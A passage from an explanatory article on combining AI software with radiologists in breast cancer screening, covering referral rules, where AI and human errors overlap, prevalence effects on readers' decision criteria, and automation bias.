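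If the errors in each pair were unrelated, the AI and the reviewer would both be wrong on the same case about ten times in 1,000. Real pairs often share more errors. In the American data from Bernstein and colleagues, a filter with a threshold of 0.05 closed the exams of 49 women with cancer, and radiologists missed 148 cancers. Nineteen cancers were in both groups, whereas unrelated errors would have produced about eight.

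A screening programme needs separate tables for cancers and healthy exams, because the thousands of healthy exams in a combined table would hide what happened to the cancers.

### Rules based on the AI's confidence

The simplest referral rule uses only the AI's score, *s*, which is its estimated probability of disease. The AI's uncertainty can be defined as 1 − 2|*s* − 0.5|, which is 1 when *s* is 0.5 and 0 when *s* is 0 or 1. The system refers every case whose uncertainty exceeds a cut-off. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025) compares several such measures, including versions that run each image through several networks and measure how much the answers vary.

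*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* introduced this approach to mammography in 2022 under the name "decision referral". Its main test used 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal exams from two German sites that had supplied no training data.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

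The software was less accurate than a radiologist on both measures, but the two together were more accurate than either alone because the software's errors were concentrated in exams with middle scores. The area under the curve was 0.951 for all exams and 0.982 for those the software decided on its own.

The improvement is less certain than it looks in the table. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so double reading had a sensitivity of 100% by definition, and the programme had caught every cancer that one radiologist missed. The simulation shows that software could do some of a second reader's work, but not that it finds cancers both readers miss. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every warning. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study.

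In a conference abstract, Bunk, Byng and colleagues, from the same team, simulated a programme with a sensitivity of 59.7%. The software detected 20.5% of the cancers that radiologists had missed, which would add about eight percentage points to sensitivity, but the actual rise was only 3.9 percentage points. Much of the difference is probably due to cancers that the software wrongly classed as normal, so the net effect of AI cannot be judged only from the additional cancers it detects.

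A newer Dutch study by Verboom and colleagues tested whether a separate measure of uncertainty helps. RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, describes the method in *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025). The AI gave each of 41,469 past exams a probability of cancer and an uncertainty value. The uncertainty value was the entropy of the probability for the most suspicious region. Entropy is highest when the probability is 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. If the uncertainty was low, the AI alone decided whether to recall the woman. Otherwise, two radiologists read the exam. The researchers chose the cut-offs on half of the women and tested them on the other half.

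| | AI certain | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of exams | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Who decides | The AI | Two radiologists |
| AI's area under the curve | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Cancers per 1,000 exams | 9.8 | 8.6 |

The combined strategy found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 under ordinary double reading, and the recall rate was almost the same. *AI Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy* reports that the AI's sensitivity was similar to the radiologists' on exams rated certain (85.4% against 88.9%) and lower on those rated uncertain. The test half had only about 77 cancers in the certain group, so the difference there is roughly three cancers, and the true gap could be larger.

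Verboom told Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the AI was uncertain about. Their errors therefore overlapped with the AI's to some extent. Referral can still work, because the radiologists only have to do better than the AI on those exams.

The referred exams also contained cancer slightly less often than the others, so a planner who judged their difficulty by prevalence would underestimate it.

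The Dutch researchers also tried referring all but the lowest-scoring exams to radiologists. To keep detection and recalls at the usual level, radiologists would have had to read 91.1% of exams, compared with 61.9% when the uncertainty measure was used. Much of this difference may come from letting the AI recall women as well as clear them, because automatic recalls can make up for cancers missed in low-scoring exams. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an uncertainty measure works better than two ordinary score thresholds.

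### Rules trained on reviewers' decisions

A confidence cut-off doesn't account for how accurate the reviewers are. It refers cases to people when the AI is unsure, even if people do worse than the AI on those cases. Learning to defer, which Madras, Pitassi and Zemel described in 2018, instead trains a system to choose between answering and passing the case to a person. In many versions, "defer" is an extra answer with its own penalty, and training balances that penalty against the penalty for errors.

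Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) developed a simpler system, CoDoC, which they describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. *Nature Medicine* published it in 2023. CoDoC uses only the AI's score, so it works with a commercial product that a hospital can't modify. It learns its rule in three steps:

1. Collect past cases with the AI's score, the clinicians' decision and the confirmed diagnosis.
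2. Estimate how often the clinicians and the AI are right at each score, separately for people with and without the disease. Smooth the estimates so that a few unusual cases don't determine the result.
3. Refer cases at the scores where the clinicians have the advantage.

For a score at which the AI would call an exam negative, the rule amounts to referring it if

*λ* × *C* > (1 − *λ*) × *H*

Here *C* is the share of all cancers that have this score and that clinicians would catch, and *H* is the share of all healthy exams that have this score and that clinicians would recall. The weight *λ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much sensitivity matters relative to specificity. If the AI would call the exam positive, referring it to clinicians is worthwhile when the false alarms they would prevent outweigh the cancers they would miss.

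Smoothing matters most when a site has little data. With few cancers, many pairs of cut-offs fit the past cases equally well, and the data don't show which will work on new cases. CoDoC and a plain search for cut-offs gave nearly identical results on large datasets, but CoDoC did better with fewer than 1,000 past cases.

Dvijotham and colleagues also showed that combining an AI with human reviewers doesn't always improve accuracy. They applied CoDoC to five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from 23,954 people in Bangladesh. Referring some X-rays to radiologists raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of the systems, without a significant loss of sensitivity, but didn't help the two most accurate systems.

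To find out whether a better rule could have helped those two systems, the researchers let CoDoC refer up to ten separate ranges of scores. They also deliberately trained it on the same cases they used to measure its accuracy, which a normal test would not allow. This gives an upper limit for any rule based only on the score, and for both systems the limit was very close to the accuracy of the AI alone. Other information, such as the patient's age, might still have revealed cases on which radiologists did better.

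Training a more complex rule to decide which cases to refer can also introduce new errors. Wundram and Baumgartner compared two learned rules with five uncertainty measures on 101,442 photographs of the retina, about 3% of which showed glaucoma, a disease that damages the nerve fibres of the eye. One learned rule mostly referred images with glaucoma, whether or not the AI would have misjudged them. Small changes in the penalty for referring an image also caused large jumps in the number referred. Most of the uncertainty measures performed better, including on images with added noise, but one reduced accuracy as it referred more images.

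No people read the images in that comparison, and the learned rules used a fixed penalty for referral instead of human decisions. The comparison therefore measured how well each rule found the AI's errors, not whether eye specialists would have corrected them. When the researchers tried images from an unfamiliar camera, none of the models classified them acceptably, so there was no point in testing referral.

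### Which cancers each side misses

*Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven studies of AI errors. One Spanish study provides an almost complete table of the errors made by the software, the radiologists, or both. It covered 15,987 exams, with 98 cancers found at screening and 15 interval cancers. The software gave low scores to 13 of the 113 cancers. All 13 were interval cancers, so the radiologists had also missed every cancer that the software missed. The software scored only two of the radiologists' 15 misses as suspicious.

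This much overlap supports using AI to close low-scoring exams, but it limits how many tumours AI can catch that radiologists overlook. Some of the overlap is unavoidable because some tumours do not show on a mammogram.

A Swedish study in the same review appears to show the opposite, but it counted only cancers found at screening, so it could not include any that both the software and the radiologists had missed. The software gave low scores to seven of the 68 cancers, and radiologists had caught all seven. Six of the seven were masses with spiky edges in dense breasts, and three measured 20 mm, so the tumours the software missed were not all tiny.

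van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) looked for typical differences in *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*. From 1,829 exams, they selected 15 cancers that the software Lunit had missed and at least one reader had flagged, and 11 that the software had flagged and at least one reader had missed. Fourteen radiologists then described all 26.

The cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those readers missed. The researchers suggest that readers more often overlooked a visible tumour, while the AI more often gave the tumour a score below its threshold, sometimes only just below. If that is right, sending cases with middle scores to human reviewers would catch some of the cancers the AI missed.

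The evidence for such a pattern is weak. Ten of the 11 cancers that readers missed came from one centre, so their size may reflect that centre's patients. Also, a cancer counted as caught by people if just one reader had flagged it, so another radiologist might miss it.

Lewis, Wells and colleagues (2026) found much less overlap in a small Australian study of microcalcifications, tiny calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer. They gave 30 mammograms, ten with cancer, to 35 readers and an AI model (*Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*).

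| Number of exams | Most readers right | Most readers wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 18 | 5 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 1 |

Only one exam, a cancer, was misread by both the AI and most of the readers. If their errors were unrelated, chance would produce about 1.4 such exams, so the result is consistent with the AI and the readers finding different exams difficult. But with so few exams, a moderate overlap could easily go undetected. The researchers also chose the AI's threshold using the same exams, and an individual reader makes more mistakes than a majority of 35 readers. They report that in their own earlier work, the AI and readers struggled with similar exams.

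Even when reviewers and the AI make different mistakes, reviewers can correct the AI's errors only if the referral rule sends them those cases. About 63% of readers correctly identified one of the two cancers the AI missed, but the AI scored it 0.087, well below the threshold of 0.2. A rule that refers only exams with scores near the threshold would not have sent this one to a person.

### Who should read the uncertain cases

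CoDoC's British results help show whether one reader or two should judge the referred exams. They cover 25,856 women, of whom 414 were diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Readings per 100 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| One reader | 62.7% | 92.8% | 100 |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% | 210 |
| AI, with one reader for referred exams | 64.4% | 96.5% | 15 |
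| AI, with double reading for referred exams | 68.3% | 96.9% | 70 |

The version with one reader had a sensitivity 3.2 percentage points lower than double reading, so Dvijotham and colleagues overstate the result when they describe that version as more accurate. Double reading of the referred exams found about 16 more cancers than a single reading, and each additional cancer took roughly 900 additional readings to find. For a programme that wants to keep its existing detection rate, these figures favour using two readers for the uncertain exams. However, like the earlier simulations, they rely on past readings.

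In the Australian study, radiologists with up to ten years' experience also had a higher sensitivity than trainees (72% compared with 53%). A referral rule calibrated on experienced radiologists could therefore fail if the service later gives the uncertain exams to trainees.

With inexperienced readers, it may be better to reverse the rule and let the AI decide when the reader is unsure. In *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening* (2026), Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues tested this in Iran with four radiologists who had two to five years' experience in mammography. The radiologists read exams from a set of 600, of which 120 had cancer. When the AI decided the exams they marked as uncertain, sensitivity rose from 54.8% to 70.5% and specificity from 83.6% to 91.1%.

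The size of the gain depends on how the researchers counted the uncertain exams. With their other method, sensitivity rose from 67.3% for unaided readers to 70.5%, an increase that could be due to chance. Specificity still rose, from 87.3% to 91.1%. The readers had also seen the AI's findings before giving their final judgement on the other exams, which may explain some of the improvement.

Cases the AI is uncertain about should therefore go to either the reviewers or the AI, whichever makes fewer serious errors on them. Each programme has to find this out for its own staff. If neither does well, another test, such as an ultrasound or MRI scan, may be more useful than another opinion on the same image.

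### Running the check before launch

Verboom told AJMC (2025) that the Dutch numbers would probably not apply directly to other countries, although the method should. A programme can run the check on its own past exams.

1. Collect exams with a confirmed outcome. Include interval cancers, because without them the table has no cancers that both readers missed.
2. Run the AI on these exams and compare its scores with decisions that readers made without seeing them. Use independent first readings where possible. In the British data, the second reader could see the first reader's opinion.
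3. Make separate joint-error tables for cancers and healthy exams. Break them down by score, so that the exams the AI would settle are separate from those it would refer.
4. Compare errors within each range. Readers should do better than the AI on the exams it would refer, and the AI should do at least as well as readers on those it would settle, once the programme has weighed missed cancers against false alarms.
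5. Estimate the upper limit by fitting the best score-based rule to all of the data, as Dvijotham and colleagues did. If even this rule barely improves on the better of the AI and the readers, referral won't improve accuracy, though it may still save time.
6. Choose the actual cut-offs on half of the women and test them on the other half. All exams from one woman should stay in the same half.
7. Repeat the comparison for the readers who will actually receive the referred exams, and for groups such as women with dense breasts.

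The check can establish little if the AI and the readers disagree on only a few cancers. With 20 such cancers in the referred range, the readers would have to be right on at least 15 before their advantage was unlikely to be due to chance. In the American data, the filter and the radiologists disagreed on 159 cancers in 114,229 exams. At that rate, finding 20 would take about 14,000 exams, and more if only cancers in the referred range count. A small programme that pools its data with others should still compare its own readers with the pooled result.

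## How reviewers' standards shift when positives become more common

A filter makes cancers more common in the queue, and people judge images differently when their target turns up more often. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) describes a laboratory experiment in which volunteers missed 7% of targets when the target was present in 50% of images, 16% when it was present in 10%, and 30% when it was present in 1%. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect. If it also works in reverse, reviewers of a filtered queue should miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms.

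### Criterion and discriminability

Signal detection theory quantifies a reviewer's discriminability and decision criterion. It assumes that each case leaves an impression of some strength. Impressions from cancers are stronger on average than those from healthy exams, but the two ranges overlap. The reviewer calls a case positive if the impression exceeds a cut-off, which is the decision criterion.

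In the standard version, both sets of impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread. Let *H* be the share of positives that the reviewer flags (the sensitivity) and *F* the share of negatives that the reviewer flags (one minus the specificity). The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations from the mean, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Then

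*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

Discriminability, *d′*, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Strict reviewers have a positive *c* and miss more positives but raise fewer false alarms than lenient reviewers, whose *c* is negative.

A reader with a *d′* of 2.4 and a *c* of 0.9 has a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 98%. If *c* falls to 0.3, sensitivity rises to 82% and specificity falls to 93%. The reader now misses fewer cancers but raises more false alarms, and is no better at recognising cancer. Improving both figures requires a higher *d′*.

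### When to call a target and when to stop looking

A reader can miss a tumour by looking at it and dismissing it, or by never looking at it. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, therefore proposed two thresholds: a criterion for judging each suspicious spot, and a quitting threshold that determines how long a person searches before answering that there is nothing to find. In their experiment, the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent" both changed with prevalence, while *d′* and the time people took to find a target did not. Eye-tracking studies that Kunar cites support the idea of a quitting threshold. When targets were rare, people made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target.

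The quitting threshold also depends on how quickly people usually find targets. In *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times*, the experimenters controlled this timing by secretly inserting targets during the search. People who were used to finding targets early gave up on empty images over three seconds (25%) sooner and inspected fewer items. A filtered queue full of obvious cancers might likewise teach readers to stop early. Decision referral, which takes the highest-scoring exams away from people, might have the opposite effect.

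### What the laboratory experiments agree on

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared low prevalence (1% to 30%) with medium prevalence (40% to 60%). The paper reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, which is measured in standard deviations.

People used a much stricter criterion when targets were rare (*g* = −1.80, 95% CI −2.14 to −1.46). Prevalence had no reliable effect on discriminability (difference in *d′* = 0.13, CI −0.11 to 0.37). Caruso and colleagues found no sign that professionals were less affected than novices.

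The shift was 0.97 larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had answered correctly. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms "absent" answers, which probably strengthens people's expectation that the next image will be empty too. Screening radiologists don't get immediate feedback, so these experiments may overstate how large the shift is in a clinic.

The average may also be too high because disappointing results went unpublished, which could explain why small studies reported larger shifts than big ones. Caruso and colleagues think differences between the experiments explain this pattern better, but they could obtain usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. The direction of the shift is well established, but its size is much less certain.

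### The same cancers in the clinic and in a test session

The effect is hard to test on working radiologists because they must not know which cases are part of the test. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so prevalence rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours.

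| | Ordinary work, about 1% cancer | Test session, 50% cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| False alarms | 20% | 27% |
| *d′* | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| *c* | 0.16 | −0.28 |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The 15 cancers that the radiologists' group had missed in the clinic were visible, because all six radiologists in the test session found seven of them and at least one found each of the other eight. The rise in *d′* is less certain, because the difference in false alarms could be due to chance.

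The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated when they believed they were treating real patients, which would have narrowed the gap between clinic and test session. But a false alarm in a test session does not lead to a biopsy, and that alone could make radiologists more willing to flag an exam. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, written by one of the researchers, suggests that low prevalence may cause about half of the cancers missed in screening. That estimate attributes most of the gap to prevalence, so it is better read as an upper limit.

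### A list in which half of the women had cancer

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tested high prevalence and AI advice on the same exams. The researchers took 758 mammograms from a Stockholm hospital, half from women diagnosed with breast cancer within two years and half from women who stayed healthy. Three radiologists, who did not know the proportion of cancers, shared the work of double reading and consensus discussion. They read all the exams without AI, then read them again six weeks later with Lunit's software, which showed a score and marked suspicious areas. The researchers compared both rounds with other radiologists' decisions in the original screening.

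| | Sensitivity | Specificity | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% | 2.4 | 0.93 |
| Half-cancer list, no AI | 81% | 67% | 1.3 | −0.21 |
| Half-cancer list, with AI | 75% | 86% | 1.75 | 0.20 |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% | 2.2 | 0.63 |

The first three rows give results after consensus, and the values of *d′* and *c* follow from the published counts.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues attribute the jump in sensitivity to radiologists gradually realising that the list contained many cancers and subconsciously lowering their standard. The criterion did become much more lenient, but the radiologists also became worse at telling cancers from healthy exams, with *d′* falling from 2.4 to 1.3. If only the criterion had changed, raising sensitivity to 81% would have lowered specificity to about 94%, or 23 false alarms among the 379 healthy women, whereas the radiologists actually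 raised 124.

Missing information is a likely cause of the drop in *d′*. The radiologists in the Swedish study had no earlier mammograms, which can show whether a suspicious spot is new, and no biopsy history or other patient details. The original readers knew about past biopsies and any symptoms the women had reported. In the American experiment, radiologists had the same images in both settings, including earlier mammograms for 46% of the cases, and *d′* did not fall. The lack of earlier images could also have made the Swedish radiologists more willing to flag findings, since they couldn't dismiss one because it had looked the same for years.

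The laboratory setting and the change of readers may have contributed too. Consensus discussion normally removes false alarms, but here it barely helped. In the original screening it cleared 20 flagged exams, of which 11 were healthy. In the study without AI it cleared 13, of which 11 had cancer. The discussions widened the gap in *d′*, which before consensus was about 2.0 in the original screening and 1.4 in the study.

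The comparison also slightly favours the original readers, because a cancer they missed would count as a healthy exam if it caused no trouble for two years.

With AI, the radiologists became stricter again and discriminated better. An earlier study had set Lunit's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so the software was much stricter than these readers. Their criterion moved about halfway towards the software's. The average time for a double reading also fell from 21 to 13 seconds.

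Nearly all of the individual changes went from positive to negative.

| | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Positive without AI | 321 | 251 |
| Changed to negative with AI | 66 | 102 |
| Of these, correct | 41 | 70 |
| Negative without AI | 437 | 507 |
| Changed to positive with AI | 2 | 4 |
| Of these, correct | 1 | 4 |

Of the 174 changes, 116 were correct. In 57 of the others, a reader withdrew a correct suspicion of cancer. After consensus, the programme would have missed 39 cancers that the radiologists had caught without AI and caught 16 that they had missed, a net loss of 23, but it would have had 71 fewer false alarms. Some of the changes would have happened anyway, because people don't judge the same image identically six weeks apart. That cannot easily explain why readers withdrew a suspicion in 168 of the changes and added one in only six, though the order of the rounds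 may have contributed, since the AI round always came second.

The radiologists mostly deferred to the AI on findings they had considered only mildly suspicious, which account for 161 of the 168 positives they withdrew. The first reader's counts don't support Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' claim that readers more often followed the AI wrongly when the signs were subtle. That reader withdrew 29 of 100 findings of architectural distortion, a subtle disturbance of the breast's normal pattern, and eight of 100 findings of calcifications. Six of the distortion withdrawals and five of the calcification withdrawals were wrong, so the reader deferred more often on subtle signs without making many more mistakes.

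Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish a shift towards the AI's criterion, which can be useful, from an increase in errors caused by relying on bad advice. The rise in *d′* suggests that the advice did more good than harm on these exams, but the radiologists with AI still discriminated less well than the AI alone. The result may not hold for radiologists who have earlier images and need less help.

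### How much of this carries over to a filtered queue

A filter that closes exams without human review usually raises prevalence to between 1% and 2.5%, far below the 50% in these experiments. How much this should reduce missed targets depends on how misses change with prevalence. If misses fall linearly with prevalence, going from 1% to 2% achieves almost nothing, but the same rise helps much more if misses fall by a fixed amount each time prevalence doubles.

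Kunar's figures fit the second pattern. Misses fell by about four percentage points each time prevalence doubled, both between 1% and 10% and between 10% and 50%. If misses had fallen in a straight line from 1% to 50% prevalence, the miss rate at 10% would have been 26%, but it was 16%. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs report a similar pattern in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, based on millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport security. Detection rose with the logarithm of a target's frequency. According to APS's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 27% of the items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time and 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time. These frequencies are for each type of forbidden item, though, so players' unfamiliarity with the rarer types may explain part of the difference.

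Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted roughly linearly with prevalence. But few of their comparisons used a prevalence below 1%, and most used one between 2% and 5%, so they provide little evidence about the range in which screening filters operate.

The estimates below apply both patterns to the American data from Bernstein and colleagues to show roughly how much the shift in standards could matter. They assume that prevalence caused the whole difference between the 30% and 12% miss rates in Evans and colleagues' experiment.

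| Exams closed | Prevalence in the queue | Caught cancers lost to the filter | Recovered, straight line | Recovered, equal gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 0 | – | – |
| 36% | 1.1% | 30 | 1 | 15 |
| 75% | 2.2% | 141 | 3 | 32 |

Even under the more favourable assumption, the change in standards would recover only half of the cancers lost at the lower threshold and less than a quarter at the higher one. The 30% improvement that Bernstein and colleagues assumed would therefore have to come partly from something else, such as better concentration. The lower standard that recovers these cancers would also produce more false alarms.

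When AI filtering makes cancer more common in the queue, radiologists should recall exams more readily only if the extra recalls do more good than harm. If they adjust to the rise in prevalence alone, they will recall too many. Suppose a radiologist finds 100 exams borderline, and four of them show cancer. If the filter closes 40 of the 100 and none of the four, the chance of cancer among the remaining borderline exams rises from 4% to 6.7%, even if prevalence in the whole queue has tripled. Many of the closed exams looked harmless to people as well, and removing those raises prevalence without making a borderline exam more suspicious. A radiologist should become more willing to recall only to the extent that the AI's score adds information that the images had not already given.

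#### High-risk and low-risk lists

The experiments are more relevant to programmes that sort exams into separate lists. In the interim MASAI counts, one in 14 exams with a score of 10 had cancer. Readers of such a list might become considerably more willing to flag an exam as suspicious. That is useful if the list is short and a consensus meeting can remove false alarms.

Exams scored 1 to 9 contain about one cancer per 1,000, by the same counts. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect readers of low-risk lists to become stricter about what they flag, which would make them miss more of the few cancers there. In a design like MASAI's, only one radiologist reads these exams, so nobody else would catch a missed cancer.

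Radiologists who alternate between the lists may not keep a separate standard for each. Son, Park and Hyun (2016), in *Separating Decision Criteria Between Two Independent Visual Searches Is Difficult*, gave people two search tasks, one with a prevalence of 10%, 50% or 90% and the other always at 50%. The prevalence of the first task affected performance on the second when the items in the two tasks looked alike, but not when they looked different. Mammograms on high-risk and low-risk lists look alike, so a radiologist who reads both on the same day may apply a similar standard to both. This could keep the radiologist from being too strict on the low-risk list, but the experiment used simple laboratory searches and did not test radiologists.

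#### A shift that appears without any change in judgement

Calculating *d′* and *c* does not remove the distortion that case selection causes. On all the exams in Bernstein and colleagues' data, radiologists had a *d′* of 2.3 and a *c* of 0.22. On the 25% of exams with the highest scores, the same readings give a *d′* of 2.4 and a *c* of −0.04. Discriminability hardly changes and the criterion becomes more lenient, as the low-prevalence effect predicts, even though none of the radiologists' decisions changed.

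The baseline for *c* must therefore also come from old readings of the exams the filter would have kept. A change will show up in the false-alarm rate within weeks, because healthy exams are plentiful. Confirming that readers are also catching more cancers takes far longer.

### When people widen a category instead

People can also broaden what they count as a positive when positives become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, asked people to pick out blue dots from a range between blue and purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when threatening faces or unethical requests became rare, people began to count milder examples. The shift occurred even when the researchers warned people about it and when they paid them to resist it.

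Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, traced the difference largely to feedback. They repeated the dot experiment (51 people in the main analysis) and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% without telling participants. The same people became stricter when they learned after each dot whether they were right, and more lenient when they got no feedback. In both conditions *d′* stayed about the same.

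Lyu and colleagues attribute this to what people can keep track of. People without feedback notice that they are saying "yes" less often than before, and may compensate by saying it more. Those who get feedback see that most of their errors are now false alarms, so they say "yes" less.

The widening effect is weaker in tasks that resemble medical work. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) analysed about 277,000 online judgements of whether a skin lesion was a melanoma or a harmless mole. With feedback, people were clearly stricter at 20% prevalence than at 50%. Without it, they were slightly more lenient at 20%, but the difference could be due to chance. In the search experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, withholding feedback generally reduced or removed the strictness but didn't reliably make people lenient.

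If a filter makes positives more common, the widening effect would reverse. Reviewers without feedback would notice that they were flagging more cases and might raise their standard, which would make them miss more positives. Screening falls between the two laboratory conditions because radiologists get only partial feedback. They can learn within weeks whether a recall was a false alarm, but they learn of a missed cancer years later, if at all.

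Filtering may change this feedback very little. In PRAIM's AI group, about 14% of recalled women had cancer. If the software had closed the exams it tagged as normal, that share would have risen only to 17%, even though cancers would have been more than twice as common among the exams left in the queue. A radiologist who judges prevalence mainly from the results of recalls would have little reason to change standards.

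### Attempts to correct the standard

Accurate feedback after each case tends to make people more reluctant to call a case positive when positives are rare. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff checking identity documents, does not support using such feedback against the low-prevalence effect. It also points out that a workplace that already knew the right answer to each case would not need a person to judge it. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people found more rare targets after researchers gave them false feedback that exaggerated how many they had missed. A hospital probably could not mislead its radiologists this way for long, and in one of the experiments, based on mammograms, people became too ready to call a case positive.

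Another approach mixes in short bursts of cases with many positives. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) describe a baggage-screening experiment with 1,000 images at 2% prevalence. The researchers interrupted these with ten blocks of 40 images at 50% prevalence, and gave feedback only during the blocks. People then missed no more targets at 2% than at 50%. But they raised more false alarms, so *d′* stayed about the same. In two later studies, one with cytologists and one with airport screeners, bursts improved *d′* as well.

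It is unclear how long the effect of a burst lasts. Chen and Howe cite evidence that it wears off within a few dozen images. In Wolfe's melanoma study, people who had just completed 80 images at 50% prevalence with feedback were more lenient throughout the next 80, and the effect showed no sign of fading when the next block came hours or days later. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. The participants included only one self-identified dermatologist, and even the low-prevalence blocks had a far higher proportion of positives than a screening programme.

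Inserting positives continuously would keep the effect from fading. Chen and Howe tested this as a replacement for double reading. In one condition, two observers viewed each image and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, each image had only one initial observer, and the researchers used the time saved to add images that always contained a target, which raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. The observers knew about the added images and received feedback on them.

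With simulated tumours, the observers found more targets, but their false alarms nearly tripled to about 20% and *d′* did not improve. An easier version with letters gave weak evidence of a higher *d′*, but observers took 22.8 seconds to decide an image was empty, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe advise against a clinical trial. Their participants were mostly students, so radiologists might do better, but the experiment gives no particular reason to expect it.

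Changing the task has shown promise in the laboratory. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the item most similar to a target in every image, whether or not a target was present. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect in three experiments with about 40 adults each. A radiologist could similarly mark the most suspicious spot on every mammogram, but would still have to apply a criterion when deciding whether to recall the woman.

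A second reader may also help, although the evidence conflicts. Kunar reports that when two people searched mammograms independently, they missed fewer rare targets because their combined decisions were less strict. Chen and Howe cite an earlier experiment in which the second person tended to miss the same targets as the first. A programme that uses a filter to remove one reader may therefore lose some protection against the misses that strict standards cause, in the cases where cancers are rarest.

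Inserted cases may be more useful for measuring the shift than for correcting it. Evans and colleagues suggest making them a routine part of quality checks, since their true answers are known. Inserting cases could also test a filter's effect on standards before anyone installs it. Adding about 16 known cancers to every 1,000 ordinary exams would raise prevalence from 0.77% to 2.3%, the level that the Norwegian filter reaches by closing 70% of exams. Radiologists would still see all the usual normal exams, so the filter's selection of exams could not explain a change in how they judged the normal ones.

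## Deciding what reviewers see of the AI's judgement, and when

A filter changes how common positives are across the whole queue. Seeing the AI's judgement can also change a reviewer's decision on a single case. Whatever filter a programme uses, it can show reviewers the AI's score before they read the case, only after they decide, or never.

Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024) explain in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* that automation bias leads to errors of omission and commission. An omission happens when a person doesn't notice that the AI has failed, and a commission when a person accepts the AI's wrong decision despite evidence against it. In screening, a typical omission is a cancer missed on an exam the AI left unmarked, and a typical commission is a healthy woman recalled because of a false mark.

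### How a label moves a reviewer

A score that appears before the images can anchor the reader's judgement. Marks and scores also influence how readers search the images. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, an eye-tracking study of 12 radiologists, readers spent more time on areas that contained lesions when they had AI support. Jessie Gommers, who worked on the study, told DOTmed that low scores seemed to reassure readers, who moved through normal exams more quickly, while high scores made them look more closely. This helps when the AI is right, and Hall (2025) reports that the area under the curve was 4% higher with AI, with no difference in reading time.

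Reviewers defer most when they are in doubt. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten Romanian radiology residents rated 223 breasts on BI-RADS, the standard scale for suspicion of breast cancer, and stated their confidence from 1 to 5. Four weeks later they saw their own answers again, together with the AI's output. They changed the category in 27.0% of readings with a confidence of 2 and 3.6% of those with a confidence of 5.

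The changes followed the AI closely. When the AI had found nothing, residents lowered 67 ratings and raised 12. When it reported high suspicion, they raised 63 and lowered three. Of all 216 changes, 131 moved closer to the rating of two expert radiologists and 80 moved further away. No group read the exams a second time without AI, so some of these changes would have happened anyway.

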